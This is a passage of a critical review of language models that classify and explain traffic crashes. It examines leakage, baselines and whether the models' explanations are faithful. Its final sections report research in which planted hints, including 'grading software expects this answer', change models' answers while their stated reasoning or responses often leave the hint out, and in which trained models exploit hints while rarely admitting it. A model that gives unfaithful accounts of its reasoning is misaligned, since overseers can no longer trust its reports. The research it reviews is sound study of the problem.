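The mix-up greatly affects the average gain. Comparing the best language model with the best conventional model on each of the six tasks gives an average gain of 41.5%, close to the reported figure. If the random forest's F1 for Washington crash types was at least 0.629, the gain on that task was at most 21%, and the average was at most about 23%.

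The random forest was nearly as accurate as the language model on two of the three Washington tasks. It classified 74.0% of crash types and 62.8% of severities correctly, compared with 76.0% and 64.8% for the larger version of SafeTraffic Copilot. The gaps were wider in Illinois, where the best language model reached 57.8% accuracy for severity and the best conventional model reached 45.4%. The language model may well be better, but nobody can tell by how much until someone compares it with well-tuned competitors. In New York, Zhu and colleagues found that tree-based models beat small language models.

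SafeTraffic Copilot kept some of its predictive ability in states outside its training data. A version trained on Illinois crashes had an average F1 of 0.608 in Illinois, 0.542 in North Carolina and 0.521 in Maine, so it had evidently learned more than the peculiarities of Illinois records. The preprint gives no results for conventional models in North Carolina or Maine, so this is not evidence that language models transfer better.

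### The Tennessee adaptation

In September 2026, Saroj and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee reported an independent adaptation of SafeTraffic Copilot. They first checked that the published code worked by running it on small sets of Washington and Illinois crash records, then rewrote Tennessee's records in the same four-part format. If Tennessee had no equivalent of a field, they listed its value as unknown. They started from the same Llama model as the smaller version of SafeTraffic Copilot.

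Saroj and colleagues drew three samples from the state's 624,392 crashes and fine-tuned a separate model on each. One sample was random, and another took about 210 crashes from every county. The third took 3,288 crashes from each severity class, because only that many fatal crashes were available. They tested each model on crashes from its own sample that they had not used to train it.

| | Random | By county | Balanced by severity |
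|---|---|---|---|
| Test crashes | 3,000 | 2,940 | 2,465 |
| Fatal test crashes | 10 | 22 | 493 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy if every answer were "no apparent injury" | 78.8% | 78.1% | 20.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 81.8% | 80.1% | 57.7% |
| Macro F1 | 46.8% | 46.3% | 57.7% |
| F1, fatal crashes | 17.4% | 26.7% | 65.9% |

The models learned something from the descriptions. On the random sample, the model reached a weighted F1 of 81.8%, while always predicting "no apparent injury" would give 69.4%. But the first two models were poor at recognising the crashes that matter most.

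In separate runs, Saroj and colleagues trained and tested a language model on the same crashes. On the random sample, its F1 for fatal crashes was 98.5%, so it had probably memorised many of the 99 fatal cases instead of learning what fatal crashes have in common. This counts against the idea that background knowledge lets a language model learn about rare outcomes from a few examples. The 69 fatal crashes in the training data for the test on unseen crashes were apparently too few to learn from, although the small number of test cases leaves this uncertain.

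The balanced model's much higher fatal F1, 65.9%, comes from a test set in which one crash in five was fatal, compared with about one in 190 in Tennessee as a whole. If the model's precision and recall for fatal crashes were both 65.9%, it would have found 325 of the 493 fatal test crashes and wrongly labelled 168 others as fatal. Of 10,000 ordinary Tennessee crashes, about 53 are fatal, and the model would find 35 of them. If it made false alarms at the same rate in every non-fatal class, it would also label about 850 non-fatal crashes as fatal, and 4% of its fatal labels would be correct. If all its false alarms were serious-injury crashes, there would be about 75, and 32% of its fatal labels would be correct.

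Saroj and colleagues warn against ranking the three models, because each had a different test set. They propose testing all three on the same set of crashes, with Tennessee's natural mix of severities. They did not compare the three with conventional models, so their results can't show whether a language model was worth using there.

### Records written after the crash

The descriptions in these studies include information that officials recorded after the crash, which is why Saroj and colleagues use the term "retrospective classification." Machine-learning researchers call input information that directly or indirectly reveals the outcome "leakage."

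Airbag status is a likely example. The Washington descriptions usually record whether each vehicle's airbag deployed. Hard impacts set off airbags, so deployment is a good clue to how badly people were hurt, but it isn't known before the crash. In Zhao and colleagues' attributions for Washington, airbag status was among the five most influential groups of sentences in 61% to 71% of cases, depending on the severity class. Many of the descriptions also record whether the driver was thrown from the vehicle.

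Whether a model should rely on airbag status depends on its purpose. An agency can reasonably use airbag status to fill in missing severity codes in old records. But if a planner lowers the speed limit in a crash description and reruns the model to see whether the predicted injury becomes less severe, the description still includes a deployed airbag, which might not have deployed at the lower speed. The model could therefore underestimate the benefit of the lower limit.

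CrashLLM's developers tested what-if questions by editing crash descriptions. Of their 842 test crashes, 63 involved alcohol. When they rewrote another 63 as if alcohol had been involved, the model predicted 10% more serious-injury crashes and three times as many fatal ones. This shows how the model responds to a statement about alcohol, but the rest of each description still came from a sober driver's crash. An analyst can also answer what-if questions with an ordered logit, by changing an input and recalculating the probabilities by hand, although *Learning Traffic Crashes as Language* presents such questions as something earlier models couldn't answer.

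Blood alcohol may also leak the outcome. In the preprint, a positive alcohol reading added about 0.45 to the score for a serious or fatal crash even when it was below the legal limit, and the amount made little difference. The developers conclude that any drinking is dangerous, but the model may instead be responding to the existence of a test result. Many Illinois descriptions state that the driver's blood alcohol was "not offered". If officials test drivers mainly after the worst crashes, a reading of any size suggests a severe crash. In Zhao and colleagues' attributions for Illinois, blood alcohol was among the five most influential groups in 85% of cases for the fatal class, but in only 20% to 31% for the other classes. Comparing drivers who tested at zero with untested drivers would help show which explanation is right, but the preprint puts both in the same category.

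The model might also be of little help to road agencies in choosing which roads to rebuild, even if it classifies crashes well. Its developers retrained it on different combinations of the four paragraphs and used Shapley values to divide the F1 score among them. For predictions of crash severity in Illinois, the paragraph about vehicles and people contributed 0.287, while the one about the road contributed 0.019.

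### What accuracy can show about reasoning

A model can get some cases right by matching phrases, because the description practically contains the answer. If one vehicle was standing in traffic and the driver behind was cited for following too closely, the crash was almost certainly a rear-end collision. For Washington crashes in which a single vehicle hit an object, the sentence about objects was among the five most influential groups in 100% of Zhao and colleagues' attributions.

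*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* tested six models from 2026 on police officers' narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models filled in six fields, such as the manner of the crash and the light conditions, without fine-tuning or worked examples. They did not predict severity. The researchers compared the answers with the official records of 4,194 crashes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High agreed with the records most often, but always choosing the most common code produced higher agreement. A set of simple keyword rules had a macro F1 comparable to that of the best model.

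The models may still have read the narratives well. They could answer "unknown", which may be the right answer when a narrative doesn't mention the light. Agreement varied more between fields than between models, and was highest for the manner of the crash and whether pedestrians or cyclists were involved. The study does show that a model can score well on crash text without much understanding, so researchers need simple rules as a baseline before they credit a score to reasoning.

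The comparison between SafeTraffic Copilot and a random forest has a similar weakness, because the two differ in several ways. The language model has billions of weights and was trained on a vast amount of other text before it was trained on crash records. It also takes sentences as input, while the forest takes columns of data, and its developers sampled the classes evenly. Any of these differences could explain its higher score. Saroj and colleagues call for comparisons with conventional models and for separate tests of structured fields and narratives, which would also help to test the input claim.

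Such tests would still not show how a model uses the text, because models that rely on different inputs, like the invented night and alcohol models, can be equally accurate. CrashLLM and SafeTraffic Copilot also give only an answer, without reasons, so their scores cannot show whether a language model's explanation of its own prediction would be faithful.

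## What studies of written accident explanations tested

Some researchers ask a language model for both a prediction and its reasons. Zhen, Shi and colleagues did this early on with crashes in Victoria, Australia, in *Leveraging Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought and Prompt Engineering* (2024). In their review, Karim and colleagues present this study, the one with reworded labels, as insight into the models' reasoning.

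### Reasoning before the answer

Zhen and colleagues selected 150 crash records from about 292,000, with 50 involving minor or no injuries, 50 involving serious injuries and 50 involving deaths. They used a template to turn each record into text, then prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 to act as a professional road safety engineer and choose one of the three classes. In another version of the prompt, they asked the models to reason about the cause of the crash before inferring its severity. Because the models tended to avoid the label "Fatal accident", the researchers also tried a softer one, "Serious accident with potentially fatal outcomes".

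Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers out of 150 were:

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Llama 3 (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51 | 51 | 68 |
| Reasoning first | 53 | 53 | 71 |
| Answer only, softer label | 68 | 60 | 74 |
| Reasoning first, softer label | 63 | 68 | 64 |

A model that always gave the same answer would score 50. With the original label, reasoning before answering added two or three correct answers per model, which is too few to mean much. With the softer label, it helped the small Llama, but GPT-3.5 gave five fewer correct answers and the large Llama ten fewer. Chen and colleagues cite this study for an accuracy gain of up to nine percentage points. That figure matches the small Llama's gain in macro F1 with the softer label, but its accuracy rose by only about five points.

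To judge the reasoning, Zhen and colleagues made word clouds from the large Llama's explanations. Its explanations of fatal crashes often contained "head-on", "excessive speed" and "losing control", and those of minor crashes contained "low speed". These words fit the classes, but many probably came from the crash descriptions. The clouds also cover only the 71 correct answers, so they don't show whether the model used the same vocabulary in the 79 wrong ones.

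The change of label is more informative than the word clouds. When GPT-3.5 reasoned first, it identified none of the 50 fatal crashes under the original label and 34 under the softer one, although the crash descriptions were the same. But the softer label is also broader, because many crashes that killed nobody were "potentially fatal". A model could therefore apply the same reasoning to both labels and still choose the softer one more often. The large Llama's results are consistent with this, since with the softer label it recognised 19 of the 50 minor crashes before reasoning and only one after.

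*CrashSage*, a later paper by two members of the same team, says that experts had confirmed the explanations in such earlier work. The 2024 study itself contains only the researchers' own reading of the word clouds and some example outputs.

*CrashSage* repeated the comparison on a simpler task, separating serious or fatal crashes in Washington State from all others. All four models were less accurate when they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o fell from 72.3% to 44.4% and GPT-4o mini from 70.8% to 44.1%, while the large Llama 3 fell by less than three percentage points. About 60% of the crashes were in the less severe class, so always choosing that class would probably have been more accurate than GPT-4o with reasoning. GPT-4o apparently labelled nearly every crash serious or fatal when it had to discuss the causes first. The paper suggests that the extra steps led the models to over-interpret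 the descriptions.

A fall this large shows that asking for reasoning can change a model's predictions, so the text is not always added to an answer that was already fixed. The fall doesn't show that the factors in the text caused the change. An agency that wants both accuracy and reasons also has a practical problem. If GPT-4o predicts better without reasoning, the explanations it writes when asked to reason come with a different, less accurate set of predictions.

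### Narration in the New York system

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate models for prediction and explanation. They tested several models on 5,000 New York collisions from October 2025. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was right in 78.3% of cases, and the simpler logistic regression was right in 73.4%. Two small language models were given summaries of the same collisions without fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 was right in 59.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 49.6%.

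The researchers therefore kept XGBoost for the predictions and used the language models for what they call communication. XGBoost can score more than 50,000 collisions a second and the language models only tens, so the system requests explanations only for high-risk collisions or places of particular interest.

The language model receives XGBoost's probabilities but none of its 400 trees. Suppose two versions of XGBoost both give a collision a 0.08 probability of being fatal, one mainly because of the hour and the other mainly because of the longitude. The prompt would be identical for both, so the language model's explanation could not reflect this difference. It might write that pedestrians are vulnerable and visibility is poor at night, which is sensible but doesn't explain how either version arrived at 0.08.

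Zhu and colleagues checked the explanations against XGBoost's attributions. For each collision, they took the three inputs with the largest SHAP values and looked for them in the explanation. Llama's explanations included 67% of these inputs, and 57% of the factors they included were among the three. The harmonic mean of the two figures, calculated like an F1 score, was 0.61 for Llama and 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1.

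This is better evidence than a word cloud, but the researchers report no score for explanations written without information about the collision. The number of people involved, the share of occupants thrown from their vehicles and the hour have the largest SHAP values overall, so a text that listed the same few dangers for every collision might also score well. Comparing each explanation with the attributions for a different collision would show how much of the 0.61 is due to such repetition. The matching also seems generous. The researchers count a remark about visibility as agreeing with a high SHAP value for night-time, but the trees might use the hour because at night drivers go faster on empty streets or are more often drunk.

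### What the attributions would add

The developers could put the SHAP values in the prompt. In an invented case, the average probability of death is 0.010, and the attributions for one collision are:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Hour (3 a.m.) | +0.040 |
| Longitude | +0.025 |
| Pedestrian involved | +0.015 |
| Average age of the people involved | −0.010 |
| Total, including the average | 0.080 |

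The language model's explanation could now include the fact that the location counted for more than the pedestrian, which the score didn't show. Two versions of XGBoost with different attributions would also produce different prompts.

But the prompt would still not show why longitude affects the trees' predictions. If the language model added that the street was a busy through-road, that would be a guess. The attributions would also still have their usual limits, and the language model could misreport them, as happened with the credit and employment decisions.

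*CrashSage* already works in roughly this way. Its developers fine-tuned the small Llama 3 on Washington crashes and reached 74.0% accuracy. Like SafeTraffic Copilot, the tuned model outputs an injury class without reasons. Software then scores each word of the crash description, and GPT-4o turns the scored text into a written summary. The paper defines a word's importance as

importance = p(answer | whole text) − p(answer | text without the word)

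The software estimates this difference from gradients instead of deleting each word and running the model again. The estimate is reliable for small changes to the input, but deleting a word can be a large change. The scoring also sets negative values to zero, so words that made the answer less likely disappear from the explanation.

One of the paper's examples is a crash near Chelan in June 2022, which the model put in the less severe class. Some of the scores were:

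| Word or phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.28 |
| 36-year-old | 3.68 |
| hit-and-run (the crash was not one) | 3.68 |
| Chelan | 3.39 |
| dusk | 2.28 |
| improper passing | 1.00 |

GPT-4o sorted these into categories and wrote a sentence or two about each. Under driver behaviour, it first said that one driver "was improperly passing when the crash occurred". A safety analyst would naturally take this as a main reason for the prediction, although the year scored more than four times as high. The scores appear beneath the summary, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

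In the other example, a motorcycle ran into the back of a stopped car, and the model classified the crash as serious or fatal. The milepost number scored 4.52 and the road label "MAINLINE" 4.37, compared with 2.68 for "motorcycle's". The paper treats this as a sign that precise location matters to severity. The model may instead have memorised particular places from its training data, or the gradient estimate may exaggerate the effect of unusual words. Deleting the milepost and rerunning the model would be a simple way to test whether it affected the classification.

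*CrashSage* then charts which high-scoring factors occur together, taking up to five from each of four categories for every crash. Driver behaviour therefore appears in the chart even for crashes where the date and the place scored higher. The paper concludes that alcohol and speed probably reinforce each other. That may be true of real crashes, but the chart is weak evidence that the model combines the two factors. The paper acknowledges that its scores are approximations and may not capture the model's internal reasoning.

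### Reasons that came from the literature

Hu and colleagues checked a language model's explanations against a conventional model trained on the same data. The data covers 1,792 trips by 68 trucks in Dongguan, China. The task is to predict whether a truck's forward-collision warning will go off on certain stretches of an expressway. It did so on 74 of the trips. The ten inputs include how much the truck's speed varied and how often the warning had already gone off during the trip.

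A fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights found 95% of the risky trips in a test sample where one trip in five was risky. The best conventional model, a small neural network, found 75%. The F1 score was 0.76 for Qwen2.5 and 0.69 for the neural network.

The researchers get the explanations from a separate prompt, in which they give the model a trip that was in fact high-risk and ask it to name the variables that contributed most. The model typically names variation in the truck's speed and in the speed of the surrounding traffic. It is explaining a label the researchers supplied, and it would get the same request for a risky trip that it had classified as safe.

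Hu and colleagues ranked variables by how often the language model named them and compared this ranking with that of a random forest. The top four variables matched. The match makes the language model's answers more credible as a description of risky trips, but the random forest is a different model, so its ranking can't show what the language model's predictions depend on.

They also tested whether the combinations of variables that the model named differed between risky and safe trips, and five of the six most frequent ones did. This result, too, describes the trips rather than the model, because a combination can differ between the two groups even if the model doesn't use it to make predictions.

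The model's account of what made a trip risky depended heavily on a research summary in its prompt. For the main system's prompt, another language model had selected 137 relevant papers out of 299 on truck safety and summarised what they found about each variable. When the researchers removed this summary and used the original Qwen model without fine-tuning, the model named the same two variables for every risky trip in most trials. Adding the summary made the answers more varied, and the top two variables then matched the forest's, though in a different order. Fine-tuning alone changed the answers only slightly.

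Hu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the explanations change little when the mix of trips changes, while the forest's ranking shifts. This stability is useful to a haulage company that wants consistent advice. But an explanation that mostly repeats the literature will also be stable, and the original model, which gave two fixed answers, was even more stable.

The most frequent combination in the model's output was varying traffic speeds and the number of earlier warnings. The researchers suggest that a lack of earlier warnings may make drivers careless about their following distance. If frequent warnings had been linked to higher risk, they could just as easily have written that the driver was already following too closely.

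### Hazardous actions in Michigan

Chen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on crashes, describe a "notable gap" in ensuring that explanations match the model's actual decision process, and call checking the explanations an ongoing challenge.

The study's own model reads a description of a two-vehicle crash in Michigan and chooses among seven classes of hazardous action, such as speeding or failing to yield, but gives no reasons for its choice. It was right in 80% of the 87,347 test crashes, compared with 71% for the best conventional model. Its macro F1 was only 0.46, and it identified almost none of the 2,515 cases of "general unsafe driving".

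To interpret the model, the researchers edited the test descriptions and measured how its probabilities changed. Labelling one driver in each crash as distracted raised the median probability of general unsafe driving by 46%. Labelling both drivers as distracted raised the median probability of "both drivers took hazardous actions" by 57%. Replacing every driver with a 16- or 17-year-old raised the median probability of speeding and stopping violations by 16%.

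These are relative changes, so a probability of 2% that rises by 46% is still below 3%. Some results are also hard to explain. When both drivers were distracted, for example, the median probability of "no hazardous action" rose by 3.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that probabilities add up to one, but that would more naturally explain a fall, since other classes had gained. Still, they measured these effects by running the model on changed inputs, so the results don't depend on a language model's explanation of its own behavior.

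### Accident videos and causation chains

Researchers increasingly train accident-video models to produce explanations along with their answers. *AITP* (2026), for example, trains a model to describe what happened in an accident and infer its main cause. It adds 26,526 videos of ordinary driving, partly so that the model learns to explain why a vehicle brakes suddenly or changes course.

Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a small vision-language model to divide responsibility for an accident between the driver with the dashcam and the other party. They trained it on ten frames per video and written notes about the accident. The model outputs each party's percentage of responsibility, the party mainly responsible and a short rationale. In one example, the rationale is that the car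 with the camera "fails to maintain a safe following distance behind a motorcycle that decelerates abruptly".

The model gave exactly the expected percentage in 79.1% of test cases, compared with 38.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without fine-tuning. But another language model produced the expected percentages, and Tamura and Shin warn against treating them as expert judgements or legal facts. They scored only the answers, not the rationales. If the model writes its output in the order they list, the rationale comes last and cannot have influenced the percentages.

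It is also unclear whether the rationale is based on the video. The notes in the dataset cover the causes of each accident and how the driver could have prevented it, so a phrase about following distance could come from them. Without the frames, exact matches fell to 24.2%, and Tamura and Shin conclude that the video contains information the text lacks. But the text-only version apparently received only the description of the scene, without the notes on causes and prevention, so the drop could be due to the missing frames, the missing notes or both.

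Singh, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata-Aware Multi-Prompt Reasoning for Zero-Shot Accident Understanding*, classified accidents in surveillance video by giving a model five prompts. Different prompts asked it, for example, to consider the vehicles' motion, consider the geometry of the contact, or rule out alternatives. The system then took a vote among the answers and used further prompts to settle close votes. The researchers describe the predictions as interpretable, but they report only benchmark scores and don't examine whether the model reasoned as each prompt asked. The system named the right type of accident in 50.6% of cases. Compared with a single prompt, the five prompts and the extra steps raised the overall score, which also covers the time and place of impact, only slightly, from 0.396 to 0.402.

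*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a system that anticipates collisions from dashcam video. An earlier version produced only a risk score, which didn't show which object had triggered an alert. The new version adds heat maps and a fine-tuned vision-language model. If that model has no access to the network that computes the score, its text, like the explanations in New York, narrates the scene without explaining the score.

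For some tasks, the explanation is the prediction. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Crash Causation Chain Inference*, trained a model to turn long investigation files into chains of causes, using a method that investigators apply by hand. In an invented example of such a chain, a parked van blocks a driver's view, so the driver notices a cyclist late and brakes too late. Experts reviewed the 4,000 cases in the dataset.

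The model scored 0.824 on an F1 measure of whether the links in the chain were correct. It scored 0.899 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order, and 97.3% of its chains had a valid structure. A chain can have a high ROUGE-L score and a valid structure and still be wrong. For example, "Driver A failed to yield to driver B" and "driver B failed to yield to driver A" assign fault to different drivers, but they share six of their eight words in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.75.

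Comparing a model's causal chain with an expert-reviewed one is a sensible test, because an investigator wants to know what caused the crash and can check each link against the file. But the comparison doesn't show how the model arrived at the chain. A model could learn that "blocked view" usually appears in the chain when a file mentions a parked van, and produce the right link without working out who could see whom.

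### Experts, language models and drivers as judges

In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives* (2025), four experts read crash narratives and judged whether each crash was related to an intersection. The two who agreed most gave the same answer in 74% of cases, and another pair did so in 61%. The experts' answers matched the official records in 58% to 70% of cases. If specialists disagree this often about a fairly simple fact, one expert's approval of a page of reasoning is an unreliable measure of its quality, and it does not show how the model reached its answer.

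Some developers use another language model as the judge. *ExpressMind* (2026), a system for running expressways, has a language model grade plans for responding to incidents. One criterion is whether a plan describes the incident, explains its causes, proposes a response and then evaluates that response. Such a judge can reward a complete and orderly text, but the text is all it has to assess.

Most studies that test explanations on drivers concern automated cars, not accident predictions. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) tested explanations of an automated car's decisions on 83 licensed drivers in a laboratory. It measured how well they understood the driving scenarios and how much mental effort this took. Fifty of the drivers were over 50, so the results may not apply equally to younger drivers. An explanation can usefully improve a driver's understanding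 of a scenario by describing the road correctly, even if it describes the software wrongly.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) comes closer to testing explanations that give wrong reasons. Participants rated videos of an automated car under three conditions. When a pedestrian crossed, the car might announce that it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist. The researchers wrote these messages and counted them as accurate if they matched the scene. By that standard, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" is accurate even if the software braked for a shadow and never detected the pedestrian. The study can show how people react to errors they can see, but not how they react to unfaithful explanations that fit the scene.

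The studies rarely had safety analysts read the explanations, although analysts would be the main users of most explanations of severity predictions. Zhu and colleagues leave user studies for later but call them important before the system is deployed. Dai, Wang and colleagues include a human evaluation and compare the time needed, and both are relevant to whether the chains are useful to people who investigate crashes.

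### What each study measured

| Study | Accuracy | What the explanations were compared with | Readers' ratings | Test of faithfulness by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhen and colleagues | Yes | The researchers' own expectations, using word clouds | No | No |
| *CrashSage* | Yes | Nothing independent | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | SHAP values of the tree model | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | A random forest's ranking and differences between trips | No | No |
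| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No written explanations | No | No |
| Tamura and Shin | Yes, against a language model's labels | Nothing | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Nothing | No | No |
| Dai, Wang and colleagues | Yes, for the chains themselves | Expert-reviewed chains | Human evaluation | No |

None of these studies tests faithfulness by intervention (changing the input or the reasoning), but two did half of such a test. Chen and colleagues edited the crash descriptions and measured the predictions, but had no written reasons to compare with the changes. Hu and colleagues removed the research summary from the prompt and recorded how the reasons changed, but not whether the predictions also changed.

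## What happens to explanations when the input is changed

Researchers outside traffic safety have tested language models' explanations by changing a model's input and comparing the effect on its answer with the explanation it gave. The accident studies do not include this kind of test.

### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They added cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

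In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length, using multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

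The same test would work on crash records. Suppose a language model classifies 200 records, none of them as fatal, and explains each answer. A researcher then adds a line to every record: "Note from the records office: probably a fatal crash." The model now classifies 60 of the crashes as fatal. Its explanations mention the note in 15 of these cases and cite only the speed, the darkness or the missing seat belt in the other 45.

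mention rate = explanations that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed = 15 ÷ 60 = 25%

The remaining 140 records don't count, because an explanation needn't mention a note that made no difference. The model isn't wrong to use the note, which might be good evidence, but an agency reading the other 45 explanations would think that speed or darkness had decided the answer. These explanations fail at least completeness, one of the four conditions for faithfulness.

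Young ran the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as effective if the model's answer changed to the suggested one, and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The five hints that added words to the question were effective in 10,276 cases.

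| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

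The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model uses explained very little of this variation. Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly, while admitting deference to an expert may conflict with training to reason independently. The hint from a professor, which the models acknowledged only about half the time, is the most relevant to crash records because it resembles an officer's remark that a crash looked fatal.

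### What counts as mentioning it

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime, but the counting method also affects the rate.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, judged that it did in 69.7% of cases. For the professor hint, the figures were 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Claude. Claude rejected 883 of the professor-hint cases that the search and panel had accepted, and accepted only two that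 they had rejected.

A crash explanation could cause the same disagreement if it began, "The records office thinks this was fatal, but the facts should decide," and then argued from the speed alone. A phrase search would count this as mentioning the note. A stricter judge would object that the explanation gives the speed as the reason, although the model's answer was different before the note was added. The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude. Mention rates from studies that count differently are therefore not comparable.

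Whether readers see the hints mentioned also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a shorter response for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Models show a similar gap on medical questions. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each question, either an invented clinical finding or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, models disclosed it in 81% to 98% of their reasoning texts, compared with 7% to 90% of their responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not disclose the bare assertion in 87% of its responses, and in 61% of those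 responses it had chosen the asserted answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for misled decisions. It caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones when it was given an open model's reasoning and guidance on what to look for. It caught at most 32% when it was given only the responses. A road agency that stores only the final explanation would lose most of this evidence, and it may have no choice, because some developers withhold their models' full reasoning.

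### Why the experiment needs a neutral note

Some of the 60 crash answers might have changed whatever the note contained. Language models can answer the same input differently on different runs, and small changes in wording can also affect the answer. A researcher can estimate how often this happens by adding a neutral note of similar length, such as "Note from the records office: entry checked," to the same records.

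Suppose the neutral note changes 20 of the 200 answers to "fatal". The hint was then probably responsible for only about 40 of the 60 changes. If all 15 explanations that mention the hint are among those 40, the true mention rate is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. Without the control, the researcher would have underestimated this rate. But some of the 15 might belong to answers that would have changed anyway, and the researcher can use the neutral note to estimate how many such answers there are but not to identify them.

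Young's *Lie to Me* has no neutral note and only one run per condition. Its sixth hint gives a rough idea of the possible error from these gaps. That hint only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, without adding any words, and this changed the answer to the suggested one in 186 of 5,976 runs. If any small alteration had that effect, about 186 of the 650 changes under the "earlier conversation" hint would have been caused by something other than what the hint said. The acknowledgement rate for that hint could then be as high as 50%, not 35.5%. The correction would be much smaller for the hints that changed thousands of answers.

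*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example that shows why single runs are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights chose option E for a mathematics problem. When a hint pointed to B, the correct answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Nothing in the text distinguishes this derivation from honest problem-solving. The model might also have found B on a second attempt without any hint.

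Repeated runs can show which individual questions a hint affects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran each question ten times with a hint and ten times without. They classed a hint as influential if it raised the share of hinted answers by at least 50 percentage points, and as not influential if it changed the share by at most 15. If the model answers "fatal" for a crash record in half of all runs, with or without the note, then comparing one run of each would wrongly suggest a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) that the note had produced the hinted answer. Ten runs of each would usually show that the note had no effect.

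Karvonen and colleagues then asked the models why they had given their answers. On exam questions where the hint had influenced the answer, the small Qwen3-8B named the hint in 9% of cases, and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights named it in 38%. When people stated their own opinion before asking for a moral verdict, the two models almost never named that opinion as a reason, even when it had changed the verdict.

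Cases in which the hint had no influence are equally necessary, because a model could achieve a perfect mention rate by attributing every answer to the hint. Claude Opus 4.8, which Karvonen and colleagues used as an outside observer, attributed every moral verdict to the user's opinion. It was right exactly half the time, because the researchers had included equal numbers of both kinds of case.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

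Zaman and Srivastava used hints to test their argument that an explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They worked mainly with three small models and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful.

At least some chains of thought that omit the hint still affect the model's answer. Replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The models were also trained to forget individual reasoning steps. In one of the three models, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step whose removal from the model's weights changed its answer.

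To give the models more chances to mention the hint, Zaman and Srivastava next generated 128 responses per question. From the responses that adopted the hinted answer, they estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion and k = 16, this probability was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. With the metadata and the black squares, it hardly rose as k increased. They take the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that many single explanations are incomplete, and they argue that chance would have produced similar rises for all three hints.

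Simple arithmetic weakens this argument. If each explanation independently has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99%

If each explanation has a 0.1% chance of containing a mention, the chance of at least one in 16 explanations is only 1.6%, and the curve looks flat. Different mention rates could therefore produce both patterns, whether or not the explanations are otherwise faithful. Scoring errors add to the doubt. Only 36% of the mentions flagged by the language model used as a judge were real, and a single false alarm among 16 explanations counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on a stricter set of explanations and reached the same conclusions, but this doesn't remove the problem for repeated sampling. In any case, an analyst normally gets only one explanation.

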